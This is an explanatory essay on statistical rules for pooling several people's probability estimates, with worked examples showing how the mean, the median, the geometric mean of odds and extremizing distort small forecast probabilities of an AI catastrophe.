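# How pooling forecasts distorts small probabilities of AI catastrophe

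## Pooling rules and what counts as distortion

A pool is a rule that turns several people's probabilities for one event into a single probability. Most published probabilities of an AI catastrophe (an event in which AI systems kill or permanently disempower a large part of humanity) pool people's estimates, usually by taking the mean or median. The choice of pool seldom matters much when the estimates are moderate, but it can change the result by a factor of a hundred when most of them are very small.

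Suppose five forecasters estimate the probability of some catastrophe this century at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% and 20%. The mean of these probabilities is 4.3%, or about 1 in 23. The median is 0.5%, or 1 in 200. A third common pool, the geometric mean of odds, gives 0.42%. Some analysts then extremize that result, which lowers it to 0.027%, about 1 in 3,700, if they use a factor of 1.5. The highest of these four results is 160 times the lowest, though all four come from the same five answers.

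In *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) give an example where three weather models put the chance that a hurricane hits Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The mean is 35% and the geometric mean of odds is 31%. A governor deciding whether to evacuate the city would probably do the same thing with either. In the five-forecaster case, however, the same two pools differ tenfold, and a careless test of accuracy would not show this difference because all four results lie far below 50%. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) make the general point that a score that only checks whether a forecast fell on the right side of 50% cannot distinguish between rules that give very different probabilities.

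### Odds, log odds and the formulas

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1 − p). A probability of 20% gives odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Small probabilities and their odds are nearly equal; for example, a probability of 1% gives odds of 0.0101. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
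| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −9.21 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| 0.5% | 1 to 199 | −5.29 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |

On the probability scale, the first four answers are within one percentage point of each other, and the fifth is far from them. The log-odds scale is unbounded and spreads the first four out. Each tenfold reduction in a small probability lowers the log odds by about 2.3, so 0.01% is about as far from 0.1% as 0.1% is from 1%.

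This second notion of distance matters because a given piece of evidence adds the same amount to a rational person's log odds, whatever they were before. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of the population and a test that comes up positive ten times as often in people who have it as in people who don't. A positive result multiplies the odds by ten, which adds 2.3 to the log odds and raises the probability to about 1%. Moving from 0.01% to 0.1% takes evidence of about the same strength, even though the probability rises by only 0.09 percentage points.

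For n forecasters with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the formulas are these.

- Mean of probabilities, also called the linear pool: (p₁ + … + pₙ)/n.
- Median: the middle answer after sorting, or the midpoint of the two middle answers when n is even.
- Geometric mean of odds, also called the logarithmic pool: convert each answer to log odds L₁ to Lₙ, take their average L̄ = (L₁ + … + Lₙ)/n, and convert back with p = 1/(1 + e^(−L̄)).
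- Extremized geometric mean of odds: multiply L̄ by a factor γ above 1 before converting back.

In the example, L̄ is −5.48, which converts to a probability of 0.42%. Multiplying L̄ by 1.5 gives −8.22, or 0.027%. The mean and the geometric mean of odds also have weighted versions that give better forecasters more weight.

The name "geometric mean of odds" comes from an equivalent method, which is to multiply the odds together and take the nth root. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2024) explains that geometric means of the probabilities themselves may not add up to 100%. For the five answers, they are 0.40% for the catastrophe and 95.3% for no catastrophe. Scaling both up until they add up to 100% gives 0.42% for the catastrophe again.

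Authors define extremizing in two ways. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, describe it as shifting the average toward the nearest extreme, zero or one. Multiplying log odds by γ does this, since 50% has log odds of zero and every other probability moves away from it. Neyman instead defines extremizing as pushing the average away from the prior, or base rate, which is the probability the forecasters share before any of them adds private evidence. If the base rate has log odds L₀, the formula becomes L₀ + γ(L̄ − L₀).

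The two definitions agree when the base rate is 50%, but for rare catastrophes they can move the pooled forecast in opposite directions. Suppose the five forecasters started from a base rate of 0.1%. Their geometric mean of odds, 0.42%, is above that base rate, so extremizing away from the base rate by a factor of 1.5 raises the forecast to 0.85%. Extremizing away from 50% by the same factor lowers it to 0.027%. Reports of extremized probabilities for rare events should therefore state both the reference point and the factor.

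### Single answers that dominate a pool

The mean of probabilities depends mostly on the highest forecasts. With ten forecasters, it can't fall below a tenth of the highest forecast, because no probability is below zero. If one forecaster answers 20% and nine answer 0.01%, the mean is 2.0%, and it would still be 2.0% if the nine had answered one in a billion. The geometric mean of odds for the original ten answers is 0.022%. In the original group of five, the 20% forecast accounts for 93% of the mean, and without it the mean is 0.40%.

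Very low answers have a correspondingly large effect on the geometric mean of odds. If the forecaster at 0.01% had answered one in a billion, the mean would have stayed at 4.3% and the median at 0.5%, while the geometric mean of odds would have dropped tenfold, to 0.042%. An answer of exactly zero has log odds of minus infinity, so it forces the pool to zero however many people disagree. Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012), in *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, call this the 0/1 forcing property. They also describe the deadlock when one source reports zero and another reports one. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, avoid this problem by defining the geometric pool only for people who give every possibility a positive probability.

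Real respondents do answer zero, so an analyst needs a way to handle zeros. Allard and colleagues suggest confining all answers to an interval such as 0.1% to 99.9%. That is harmless for a question about rock types, but here the floor would be higher than one of the actual answers, 0.01%. Raising that answer to 0.1% lifts the geometric mean of odds from 0.42% to 0.66%. If the lowest forecaster had answered zero, a floor of 0.1% would give the same 0.66% and a floor of one in a million would give 0.17%, so the analyst's choice of floor would change the result by a factor of about four.

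A market price is also a pool, though nobody calculates it with a formula. Traders who disagree about an event buy and sell a contract that pays out if the event happens, and the price settles through their trades. *Condorcet Markets* (2023) treats a market as a function from the traders' beliefs to an equilibrium price. The function depends on how traders behave. In a model with one particular form of risk aversion, *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (2022) derives a limiting price equal to the geometric mean of the traders' beliefs.

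### Calibration and the full-information probability

Judging whether any of these results is too high or too low requires a standard. An obvious candidate is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Satopää and colleagues formally define a forecast as calibrated if, among the cases where it equals p, the event has probability p. For example, a weather forecaster is calibrated at 10% if it rains on a tenth of the days with a 10% forecast.

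Calibration is a good test for a forecaster or a pool with a long record, but it is a much weaker test for a single event and doesn't determine the right probability for that event. Someone who gives the long-run average rate of rain every day is calibrated, and so is someone with a good radar who says 2% today and 90% tomorrow. Similarly, the forecasters who answered 0.01% and 20% could both be well calibrated over a lifetime of forecasts but know different things about this catastrophe.

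For a one-off event such as an AI catastrophe, the more useful standard is the full-information probability, which is the probability a rational person would hold after seeing all the forecasters' evidence. Satopää and colleagues call a pool that achieved this the "oracular" aggregator and treat it as the upper bound on what any pool could do, since a pool cannot use more information than its forecasters have between them. The standard depends only on evidence people hold now, so it doesn't require a series of similar catastrophes or a "true" chance of catastrophe existing in the world, a notion Satopää and colleagues regard as controversial.

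A pooled probability is inflated if it is above the full-information probability and deflated if it is below. If the full-information probability in the example were 0.1%, the mean would be inflated 43-fold and the geometric mean of odds about fourfold, while the version extremized away from 50% would be deflated by a factor of nearly four. If the full-information probability were 10%, all four pools would be deflated.

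Nobody can observe the full-information probability or, in general, calculate it from the forecasts. Satopää and colleagues show why with a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters must say how likely it is to be the two-headed one. Each sees a flip that lands heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin as with the fair one, so the odds move from 1 to 1 to 2 to 1, and both forecasters answer 2/3. That is also the full-information probability if they watched the same flip. But if they watched separate flips, the two heads together raise the odds to 4 to 1, and the full-information probability is 4/5. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so nobody can tell from them alone which probability is correct. In the second case, no average of the forecasts could reach 4/5, because both are lower.

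Waiting for the outcome does not settle which estimate is right. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, that favors the 0.42% estimate over the 4.3% estimate by a factor of only 1.04, because both put the chance of no catastrophe above 95%. A hundred comparable, independent events would let us distinguish the estimates fairly well, but no such series exists for AI catastrophe. The chance of seeing no catastrophe in that many events is 66% if the lower estimate is right and about 1% if the higher one is.

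The weak point in the definition is the term "rational person". Dietrich and List distinguish people who hold different private information from people who hold the same information but interpret it differently. Showing the second group all the evidence changes nothing, because they have already seen it. The full-information probability is then a single number only if there is only one rational starting point and one rational way of weighing the evidence. That is true for coins, but AI catastrophe has no agreed base rate, so two careful people could read everything and still give different probabilities. The full-information probability is still the best standard available for a single event, but it may be a range rather than a single number.

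### Information differences and noise

Forecasters can disagree because they have different relevant evidence (an information difference) or because their answers vary in ways unrelated to whether the event happens (noise).

Neyman gives an example of two people whose probabilities differ because they have different information. A monster is hiding under one of three beds. One person looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives that bed a probability of 0.04%. Another looks under the second bed, also sees nothing, and gives the first bed 49.98%. Their probabilities for the first bed differ more than a thousandfold, though neither person has made a mistake. Combining their evidence gives the first bed about 0.08%, close to the answer of the person who looked there.

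Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate noise with a case from the philosopher David Christensen. Five friends split a restaurant bill equally and add a 20% tip. All of them can read the total, but one works out in her head that each share is $43, and another makes it $45. They have the same information about the bill, so the $2 gap must come from at least one arithmetic mistake. Probability estimates can vary in the same way when a tired respondent misplaces a decimal point, or picks 1% on Monday and 3% on Friday without learning anything in between.

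Some disagreements are hard to classify as either error or a difference in information. Two analysts may read the same documents and attend to different parts of them. Satopää and colleagues count this as an information difference, since each answer reflects evidence that the other analyst left unused. They are skeptical of models that treat all disagreement as error, which they describe as assuming that people apply the same procedures to the same data and make many small mistakes. Their objection is fair for professional forecasters on political questions, the kind of case they have in mind. It has less force for a member of the public who must choose between 0.01% and 0.1% and has no feeling for the difference.

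The five answers in the example fit either account. Perhaps the forecaster at 0.01% has studied a safeguard unknown to the other four, in which case the full-information probability could be well under 0.1%. Or perhaps all five have read the same report, would settle near 0.5% if they thought for longer, and gave answers that differ from that figure only by chance. An analyst with only the numbers cannot tell which account is right. It would help to ask the forecasters for their reasons, and to ask them the same question again a month later, since answers that change without news are at least partly noise.

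## What theory predicts when forecasters differ in information or in noise

Noise and information differences call for different corrections, and for tiny probabilities the two corrections can go in opposite directions. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) give two explanations for why averages of many people's probabilities match outcomes better when moved toward 0 or 1. First, random error tends to pull an average toward 50% because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1. Second, forecasters know they have only part of the available information and hedge accordingly, so the average is too cautious even if nobody makes a mistake.

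### Noise near the bottom of the scale

Suppose everyone who answers a survey has the same evidence and would all reach 0.1% if they thought about it carefully, but their actual answers scatter around that figure. Assume the errors follow a normal distribution in log odds with a standard deviation of 1.5, so that about two-thirds of the answers fall between 0.022% and 0.45%. This spread is roughly half that of the five answers in the earlier example, whose log odds have a standard deviation of 2.9.

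| Error in log odds | Stated probability | Distance from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| +3.0 | 1.97% | +1.87 points |
| +1.5 | 0.45% | +0.35 points |
| 0 | 0.10% | 0 |
| −1.5 | 0.022% | −0.08 points |
| −3.0 | 0.005% | −0.095 points |

Upward errors move an average of probabilities more than downward errors of the same size in log odds. A downward error can take at most 0.1 percentage points off an answer, because the answer cannot go below zero, while an upward error can add several points. The mean probability is therefore 0.30%, three times the considered view of 0.1%. Only 23% of respondents would answer that high, and the 6% who answer above 1% account for nearly half of the mean.

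For tiny probabilities, the mean is about e^(σ²/2) times the considered view, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. For σ = 1.5 this gives 3.1, slightly above the exact 3.0 because the approximation ignores the ceiling at 100%. The inflation grows quickly with σ. The mean would be 0.16% at σ = 1 and 0.64% at σ = 2. Surveying more people would not correct this, because it would only estimate the inflated mean more precisely.

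The same errors distort the mean much less in the middle of the scale. A considered view of 20% would produce a mean of 27%, and one of 50% would produce a mean of 50%.

The median avoids this problem. Half the errors are upward and half are downward, so the middle answer stays near 0.1% however large the upward errors are. The geometric mean of odds also stays near 0.1%, because it averages the log-odds, and these errors cancel on that scale. Neither is exact in a small sample. With 25 respondents, the geometric mean of odds would typically fall within a factor of 1.35 of the considered view, and the median within a factor of about 1.5.

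### Errors that are not symmetric in log odds

Baron and colleagues say that the median avoids this distortion and that the average of log odds "arguably" does too. Their caution about log odds is justified, because the result depends on how the errors are distributed. Satopää and colleagues describe the general method behind all such pools, which is to convert each answer to some scale, average the converted answers, and convert the average back. This method recovers the considered view if the errors average zero on the chosen scale, and there is no general reason why that scale should be log odds.

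Suppose the considered view is again 0.1%, but nine respondents in ten answer 0.02% and the tenth answers 0.82%. The errors average to zero in probability, so the mean is exactly 0.1%. The median is 0.02% and the geometric mean of odds is 0.029%, both far too low. A survey could produce this pattern if most people round a small risk down to almost nothing and a few overreact to it.

Suppose instead that four of five respondents answer 0.1% and the fifth misplaces the decimal point by two places and answers 10%. The mean is 2.1%, the geometric mean of odds is 0.26%, and the median is still 0.1%.

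Unlike the other pools, the median requires errors to be upward as often as downward. This condition is the same for probabilities and log odds, because converting one to the other preserves the order of the answers. The condition fails if, for example, 60% of respondents err upward, in which case the median is too high. No pool, including the median, can remove an error that all respondents share.

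### Adding up separate evidence

If five forecasters' estimates contain no noise and all equal 0.3%, then the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are also 0.3%. But suppose each forecaster used a separate piece of evidence, and the pieces are independent given the outcome. This means that, for someone who already knew whether the catastrophe would happen, one piece would not help predict another. Neyman notes that the exact answer in this case comes from adding up every forecaster's change in log odds from the base rate, which is equivalent to multiplying the factors by which they changed the odds.

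| Step | Base rate of 1% | Base rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Odds at the base rate | 1 to 99 | 1 to 9,999 |
| Odds each forecaster states | 1 to 332 | 1 to 332 |
| Effect of one forecaster's evidence | divides the odds by 3.36 | multiplies the odds by 30.1 |
| Effect of all five pieces | divides the odds by 426 | multiplies the odds by 24.7 million |
| Odds given all the evidence | 1 to 42,000 | 2,470 to 1 |
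| Full-information probability | 0.0024% | 99.96% |

The average of the same five forecasts, 0.3%, can be far too high or far too low, depending on the base rate. If the base rate is 1%, every forecaster has found something mildly reassuring. Together, these five separate pieces of evidence make the catastrophe very unlikely, so the average is too high by a factor of more than 100. If the base rate is 0.01%, every forecaster has instead found something alarming, and the combined evidence makes the catastrophe nearly certain. The average is then too low by a factor of more than 300.

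For k forecasters with log odds L₁ to Lₖ and a base rate with log odds L₀, the sum is L₀ + (L₁ − L₀) + … + (Lₖ − L₀), which equals L₁ + … + Lₖ − (k − 1)L₀. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2019) gives an intuitive explanation of the last term. Every forecast includes the base rate, so five forecasts include it five times, but the pool needs it only once. An ordinary average doesn't remove the four extra copies, so it stays too close to the base rate.

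The two-base-rates example shows that correcting for unshared evidence about rare events requires extremizing away from the base rate rather than away from 50%. Extremizing away from 50% always lowers a forecast of 0.3%, which is the wrong direction if the base rate was 0.01%. With the full factor of five, it lowers the forecast to about 1 in 4 trillion, which is absurd under either base rate.

Satopää and Ungar (2015) define extremizing that way in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*. According to Lichtendahl and colleagues, however, many published extremizing methods either assume a base rate of 50% or leave the base rate out. This does little harm on questions with a base rate near 50% but a great deal on questions about catastrophes.

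The calculation assumes that the five forecasters share a base rate, but for AI catastrophe they may not. One may start from the extinction record of mammal species and another from what happened to less capable groups that met more capable ones, and both may end at 0.3%. Each answer then combines evidence with a starting point, and nobody can separate the two without asking the forecasters where they started.

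### Overlapping evidence

Forecasters rarely have five fully independent pieces of evidence, since they read many of the same reports. Satopää and colleagues built their partial-information model to handle this overlap. They treat all the evidence about an event as a pool of tiny particles, positive if they favor the event and negative if they count against it. The event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of only some of the particles and states the probability, given that sum, that the total is positive.

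In the simplest version, two numbers describe the group. One is δ, the share of all the evidence that each forecaster sees. The other is λ, the share of one forecaster's evidence that any other forecaster also sees. If δ = 0, forecasters have seen no evidence and answer 50%, the base rate in this model, and if δ = 1, they know the outcome.

Satopää and colleagues work on the probit scale, which resembles log odds but uses the normal distribution for the conversion. They ask by what ratio one would have to multiply the forecasters' average probit score to reach the full-information probability. The ratio varies from case to case even when δ and λ are fixed, and its distribution is centered on

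N/(1 + (N − 1)λ) × √((1 − δ)/(1 − δ′)),

where N is the number of forecasters and δ′ is the share of the evidence that they hold between them. The first factor counts how many separate bodies of evidence the forecasts are worth. The second reflects the fact that a group with more of the evidence has less left to be unsure about.

Two forecasters might each see 30% of the evidence and each give a probability of 30%. If they see the same evidence, the ratio is 1 and the full-information probability is 30%. If half of each forecaster's evidence is shared, the ratio is centered on 1.5 and the full-information probability on about 22%. If they share no evidence, the ratio is 2.6 and the full-information probability is 8%. Satopää and colleagues expect the right amount of extremizing to rise with the number, expertise and diversity of the forecasters, and to fall when they collaborate or when the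 problem is hard.

They also prove that the average is more likely than not to need extremizing whenever the forecasters' evidence differs at all. That probability applies across many questions. On any single question the ratio can take any value, including one below 1, so extremizing can make a particular forecast worse.

Satopää and colleagues leave base rates other than 50% to later work, which limits the direct use of their formula for rare events. A result of Neyman's carries over more easily. In his model, each forecaster receives a normally distributed signal that tends to be higher if the event is going to happen and lower if it isn't, and the signals are correlated with one another. Neyman derives the best weights for a base rate of 50%, but the strength of the evidence does not depend on the base rate, so the same weights apply to changes from any starting point. If all k forecasters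 have equally strong signals and every pair of signals has correlation ρ once the outcome is fixed, the extremizing factor is

γ = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ),

which goes into the earlier formula for extremizing away from the base rate. The weights that Lichtendahl and colleagues derive for interchangeable experts have the same form. The next table applies the formula to the five forecasters at 0.3%.

| Correlation of signals | Factor γ | Result with a base rate of 1% | Result with a base rate of 0.01% |
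|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.0024% | 99.96% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.035% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.13% | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.24% | 0.57% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Even a moderate correlation, ρ, greatly reduces the factor γ. As the group grows, γ approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5 it stays below 2 however many forecasters join. The results are still very sensitive to ρ, which is hard to estimate because doing so requires forecasts by the same people on many questions. A survey in which each person gives one forecast about a single catastrophe does not provide that data.

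### Why averages of calibrated forecasts are not extreme enough

The examples so far assume particular kinds of evidence, but a more general result requires only that the forecasters be calibrated. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of two or more differing calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and stays too close to the base rate. Satopää and Ungar extended the theorem from yes-or-no events to quantities such as economic growth.

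If a forecast is calibrated, its covariance with the outcome equals its own variance. When several such forecasts are averaged, the pool's covariance with the outcome is the average of their variances. But the pool's own variance is smaller than that, because the forecasters' differences partly cancel. The pool therefore varies too little. When it rises one percentage point above the base rate, the frequency of the event rises by more than one point on a best-fitting straight line.

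In a simple example, a hazard strikes in 1% of cases, and two forecasters each watch a separate alarm. Each alarm sounds in 80% of the cases where the hazard strikes and in 5% of the cases where it doesn't. Each forecaster correctly answers 13.9% if their alarm sounds and 0.21% if it stays silent, so both are perfectly calibrated. In a million cases, the pooled forecasts compare with the outcomes as follows.

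| Alarms | Cases | Times the hazard strikes | Frequency | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both silent | 893,875 | 400 | 0.045% | 0.21% | 0.21% |
| One sounds | 97,250 | 3,200 | 3.3% | 7.1% | 1.8% |
| Both sound | 8,875 | 6,400 | 72% | 13.9% | 13.9% |

Over the whole million cases, the mean of probabilities averages exactly 1%, the true frequency of the hazard. Satopää and Ungar show that every weighted average of calibrated forecasts has this property. Yet the mean is wrong in every row. It is almost five times too high in the most common situation, where both alarms are silent, and this is offset by the rare cases where both sound, when it is a fifth of what it should be. The geometric mean of odds has the same errors in those two rows, and it also averages only 0.49% over all the cases.

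Switching to the median doesn't help. Satopää and Ungar point out that measures of central tendency reduce variance, while a pool that gathers information should increase it. Satopää's *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* shows that a pool cannot use all the information in calibrated forecasts if it always lands strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts when any two differ. The only exceptions require mathematical conditions that a finite number of forecasters cannot meet.

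One proposed repair, from *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), passes the weighted average through a curve taken from the beta distribution, which makes the pool more flexible than the plain average. An analyst can fit this curve to past forecasts whose outcomes are known. No such forecasts exist for AI catastrophe, so the curve would have to be fitted to other questions with similar base rates and a similar overlap in the forecasters' evidence.

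These theorems apply to a survey only if its forecasts are calibrated, and noisy forecasts are not. In the noise example, a respondent who answers 2% and one who answers 0.005% face the same risk of 0.1%, so neither answer matches the frequency of the event. The Ranjan and Gneiting theorem then does not justify extremizing. Satopää shows that a milder version of the problem remains when forecasts are calibrated judgments plus errors centered on zero. Under some technical conditions, the center of even a very large group of such forecasts still leaves information unused. But this result concerns people who have different evidence. If they all have the same evidence and differ only through error, there is no unused information to recover.

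### When a pool should be made less extreme

Extremizing would make the forecast worse in the middle row of the alarm table. When one alarm sounds, the mean forecast is 7.1%, but the hazard strikes 3.3% of the time. The mean is already too far above the 1% base rate, so the correction should move it back toward that rate. Lichtendahl and colleagues call this anti-extremizing, and they find two circumstances in which it is needed.

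One of them is evidence that all the forecasters share but that the person pooling the forecasts has not seen. In their example, two experts forecast whether a borrower will default, with a base rate of 50%. Each has seen the records of two past borrowers. Each expert adds one imaginary default and one imaginary repayment to the record, then reports the proportion of defaults. The first expert saw two defaults and answers 3/4. The second saw one default and one repayment and answers 1/2. The mean is 62.5%.

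If the experts saw four different borrowers, three of the four defaulted, and the same rule gives a full-information probability of 4/6, or 66.7%, so the mean needs extremizing. If one borrower appeared in both experts' records, that borrower must have defaulted, because the first expert saw only defaults. The experts then saw three borrowers in total, two of whom defaulted, and the mean is too extreme because the full-information probability is 3/5, or 60%.

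The reversal occurs because the mean gives the shared record too much weight. Someone with all three records would give each a weight of one-fifth, but the mean gives the shared record one-quarter and each private record one-eighth. The private records, one default and one repayment, cancel out, so the excess weight on the shared default pushes the mean too far toward default. If the second expert had also answered 3/4, all three records would have been defaults. The full-information probability would then have been 80%, and the mean of 75% would again have needed extremizing. Shared evidence thus weakens the case for extremizing in general, but reverses it only when the private evidence does not support the shared evidence strongly enough.

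Anti-extremizing can also be right when the forecasters share no evidence, provided their forecasts lie on opposite sides of the base rate. In a version of the model with normally distributed data, if the base rate is 19% and two experts answer 36% and 10%, the mean is 23%, but the formula of Lichtendahl and colleagues gives 21%. The mean is too far above the base rate because it counts every percentage point equally, although a point near zero represents more evidence than a point near the middle of the scale.

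This effect is much stronger for rare events. Suppose the base rate is 1% and two forecasters with independent evidence answer 5% and 0.1%. The mean is 2.55%, which suggests that the evidence on balance raises the probability. Adding both forecasters' changes in log odds to the base rate's log odds gives 0.52%, which is below the base rate because the reassuring evidence is stronger. The geometric mean of odds is 0.72%, which is also below the base rate but should be further from it. Whether to extremize or anti-extremize therefore depends on the pooling method as well as the evidence.

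Lichtendahl and colleagues tested their approach on statistical models' forecasts of loan defaults, which occurred in 8.5% of cases, and of defects in used cars, which occurred in 12.3%. Their pool, which includes the base rate, was more accurate than the existing methods. The test supports using base rates, but these events are far more common than the catastrophes considered here. The forecasts also came from algorithms trained on the same records, so they don't contain the slips that people make.

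### Noise and information in the same survey

Real forecasts differ in both information and noise. Noise pulls the mean toward 50%, so correcting for it always lowers a tiny probability. Correcting for unshared evidence moves the estimate away from the base rate, which can raise or lower it.

Suppose the answers in a very large survey have a mean of 0.3% and a geometric mean of odds of 0.1%, as in the noise example, and that the respondents' signals have a correlation of 0.6, which gives a factor of about 1.7. If the base rate is 1%, the corrected figure is 0.021%, so the mean is 14 times too high. If the base rate is 0.01%, the corrected figure is 0.46%, so the mean is too low, because the neglected evidence lowered it by more than the noise raised it.

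Extremizing also magnifies the noise left in the pooled forecast. If five respondents' log odds have errors with a standard deviation of 1.5, their average has a standard error of 0.67, enough to double or halve a tiny probability. After extremizing by a factor of five, the same error changes the result 29-fold. Full extremizing is therefore a poor choice for a small group of noisy respondents, even if their evidence is independent.

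Baron and colleagues suggest that the median can help tell the two distortions apart, because noise shifts the mean but not the median, while hedging shifts both. An analyst can use a set of questions with known outcomes to measure how much extremizing the median and the mean each require. The amount the median requires points to unshared information, and the extra amount the mean requires points to noise. An analyst can't run this test on a single unresolved question.

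The table below gives the direction of each pool's error and the assumption behind it. It covers pooled probabilities well below 50%, and "below" and "above" mean that the pooled probability is below or above the base rate.

| Pool | Noise only | Information differences, result below the base rate | Information differences, result above the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | Inflated if errors are symmetric in log odds; about right if they average zero in probability | Inflated, assuming calibrated forecasters whose evidence adds up in log odds | Deflated if the evidence is independent and every forecast is above the base rate; can be inflated if forecasts lie on both sides |
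| Median | About right if errors are upward as often as downward | Inflated if the evidence is independent and every forecast is below the base rate | Deflated if the evidence is independent and every forecast is above the base rate |
| Geometric mean of odds | About right if errors average zero in log odds; deflated if they average zero in probability | Inflated, assuming equally strong signals with a correlation below 1 | Deflated, on the same assumption |
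| Geometric mean of odds, extremized away from 50% | Deflated if errors average zero in log odds | Inflated if the factor is too small for the distance to the base rate and the overlap, deflated if it is too large | Deflated, by more than without extremizing, assuming equally strong signals with a correlation below 1 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized away from the base rate | Deflated below the base rate and inflated above it, if errors average zero in log odds | About right if forecasters share the base rate and the factor matches the overlap | About right, on the same assumption |

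## The dispute over averaging probabilities or averaging log odds

To correct a pool for separate evidence, analysts need a shared base rate and an estimate of how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. Analysts of AI risk usually have neither, so they use simple averages. The researcher Jaime Sevilla recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default. The philosopher Toby Ord and others defend the mean of probabilities for many uses. Much of their disagreement depends on whether each forecaster has already taken the others' views into account.

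### Sevilla's case for log odds

Sevilla argues that the mean discards most of the information in a very low forecast. Suppose an outsider gives an event 10% and an insider with privileged information gives it 1 in 1,000. The mean is 5.05%, and the geometric mean of odds is 1.04%. If the insider had said 1 in 10,000, the mean would hardly change, to 5.005%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall to 0.33%.

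The example favors the lower answer by stipulating that the insider knows more, and an analyst who knew that should give the insider extra weight under any pooling method. Sevilla replied that the point holds for two equally well calibrated experts. But an answer near zero doesn't always reflect stronger evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, which argues against Sevilla's position, gives the example of 20 coin flips. One expert gives every possible sequence the same probability, about 1 in a million, and another gives one particular sequence 10%. Although 10% looks more moderate, the expert who gives it is claiming remarkable knowledge of the coin. For that sequence, the mean probability is 5% and the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 3,000.

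A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* built a model in which averaging log odds works better than averaging probabilities. A probability starts at 50% and drifts as news arrives, staying calibrated throughout, and its final value sets the chance that the event happens. Each expert reports the probability at one random moment without knowing how early or late that moment is. The best pooled forecast would be the latest reading, but nobody knows which one that is. Later readings tend to lie further from 50%, so extreme answers should get more weight, and averaging log odds gives them more. In simulations, it beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings. The starting point matters, because if the probability had started at 0.1%, an answer of 20% would be a much stronger sign of late news than an answer of 0.05%.

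Sevilla's other theoretical argument concerns the order of pooling and updating. Suppose two forecasters give a catastrophe probabilities of 1% and 10%, and then both see evidence they consider ten times as likely when the catastrophe is coming as when it isn't. The analyst can pool the old forecasts and update the result, or let each forecaster update and then pool the new forecasts.

| Pool | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
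|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 36.8% | 30.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 25.1% | 25.1% |

A pooling method is called externally Bayesian if updating each forecast on the same evidence and then pooling gives the same answer as pooling first and then updating. The name comes from the fact that, from the outside, the group behaves like one person updating by Bayes' rule. Averaging log odds has this property because evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 adds 2.3 to each forecaster's natural log odds and therefore to the average.

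Critics answer that the mean fails the test only if the analyst keeps the weights fixed. Suppose the evidence had a 50% chance of appearing if the catastrophe is coming and a 5% chance otherwise. The forecaster at 10% would have given it a 9.5% chance of appearing, and the forecaster at 1% would have given it 5.45%. If the two represent rival hypotheses, the weight of the forecaster who expected the evidence more should rise from 50% to 64%. The weighted mean of the updated forecasts is then 36.8%, the same as when the analyst pools first and then updates.

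A pooling method is externally Bayesian if updating on shared evidence gives the same result before or after pooling. Averaging log odds has this property, and averaging probabilities nearly has it when the probabilities are tiny. For example, if two forecasts are 0.01% and 0.1% and new evidence multiplies the odds by ten, averaging the probabilities before updating gives 0.547%, and averaging them after updating gives 0.545%. Sevilla considers external Bayesianity weaker support for averaging log odds than the method's accuracy on resolved questions.

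### If one forecaster is right

The main argument for averaging probabilities makes a different assumption about why experts disagree. It assumes that one expert gives calibrated probabilities that use all the available information, that the others add nothing, and that nobody can tell which expert is the good one, even after seeing the answers. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that the right probability is then the mean of the experts' probabilities.

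Suppose a fair coin chooses between an event with a 50% chance and an event with a 0.1% chance. In 10,000 rounds, the 5,000 heads produce about 2,500 events and the 5,000 tails produce about 5. The chosen event therefore has a 25.05% chance of happening, which is the mean of the two probabilities. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.07%, and an insurer who set prices using that figure would lose money over many rounds. For someone who has seen the coin, the full-information probability is either 50% or 0.1%. The mean is the average of those two values, and nobody can give a better forecast before seeing the coin.

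Ord reaches a similar view by thinking about decisions. In his example, the choice is between a sure gain of 10 and a gamble that pays 500 with a probability that two experts put at 10% and 0.1%. The gamble is worth 25.25 using the mean and about 5 using the geometric mean of odds, so it is the better choice only under the mean. If the lower estimate drops to one in a billion, the gamble is still worth 25 using the mean. Using the geometric mean of odds, it would not be worth taking even if the prize were a thousand times larger, which Ord finds crazy given that one expert puts the chance of winning at 10%. The same reasoning applies to spending on precautions against a catastrophe, because the expected loss is proportional to the probability, not to its logarithm.

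Ord advises working out the quantity of interest under each estimate and only then averaging, so he doesn't recommend averaging the probabilities for every purpose. Suppose two experts put an institution's yearly chance of failing at 10% and 0.1%, and a decision depends on how long it will last. It would last 10 years on average at the higher rate and 1,000 at the lower one, so if the experts are equally likely to be right, its expected lifespan is 505 years. The mean probability implies only about 20 years, and the geometric mean of odds about 100.

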